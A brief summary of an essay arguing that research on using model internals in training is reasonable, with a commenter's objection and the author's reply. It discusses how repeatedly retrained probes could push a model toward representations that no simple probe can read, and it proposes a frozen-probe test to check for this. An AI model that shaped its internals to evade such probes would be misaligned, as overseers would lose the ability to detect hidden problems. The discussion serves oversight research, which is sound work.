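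*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that researchers should find out which methods do damage rather than forbid them all. All training optimizes an imperfect measure of what developers want, and nobody has shown that internal measures are worse than others. The essay raises more concern about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because they push the model towards representations that no simple probe can read. A commenter objected that AI companies will adopt any technique that seems to work unless someone has already proved that it hides problems, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The essay's author replied that outsiders should be able to demonstrate such damage easily, for instance by training a model against a frozen probe and checking whether a new probe still works on it.
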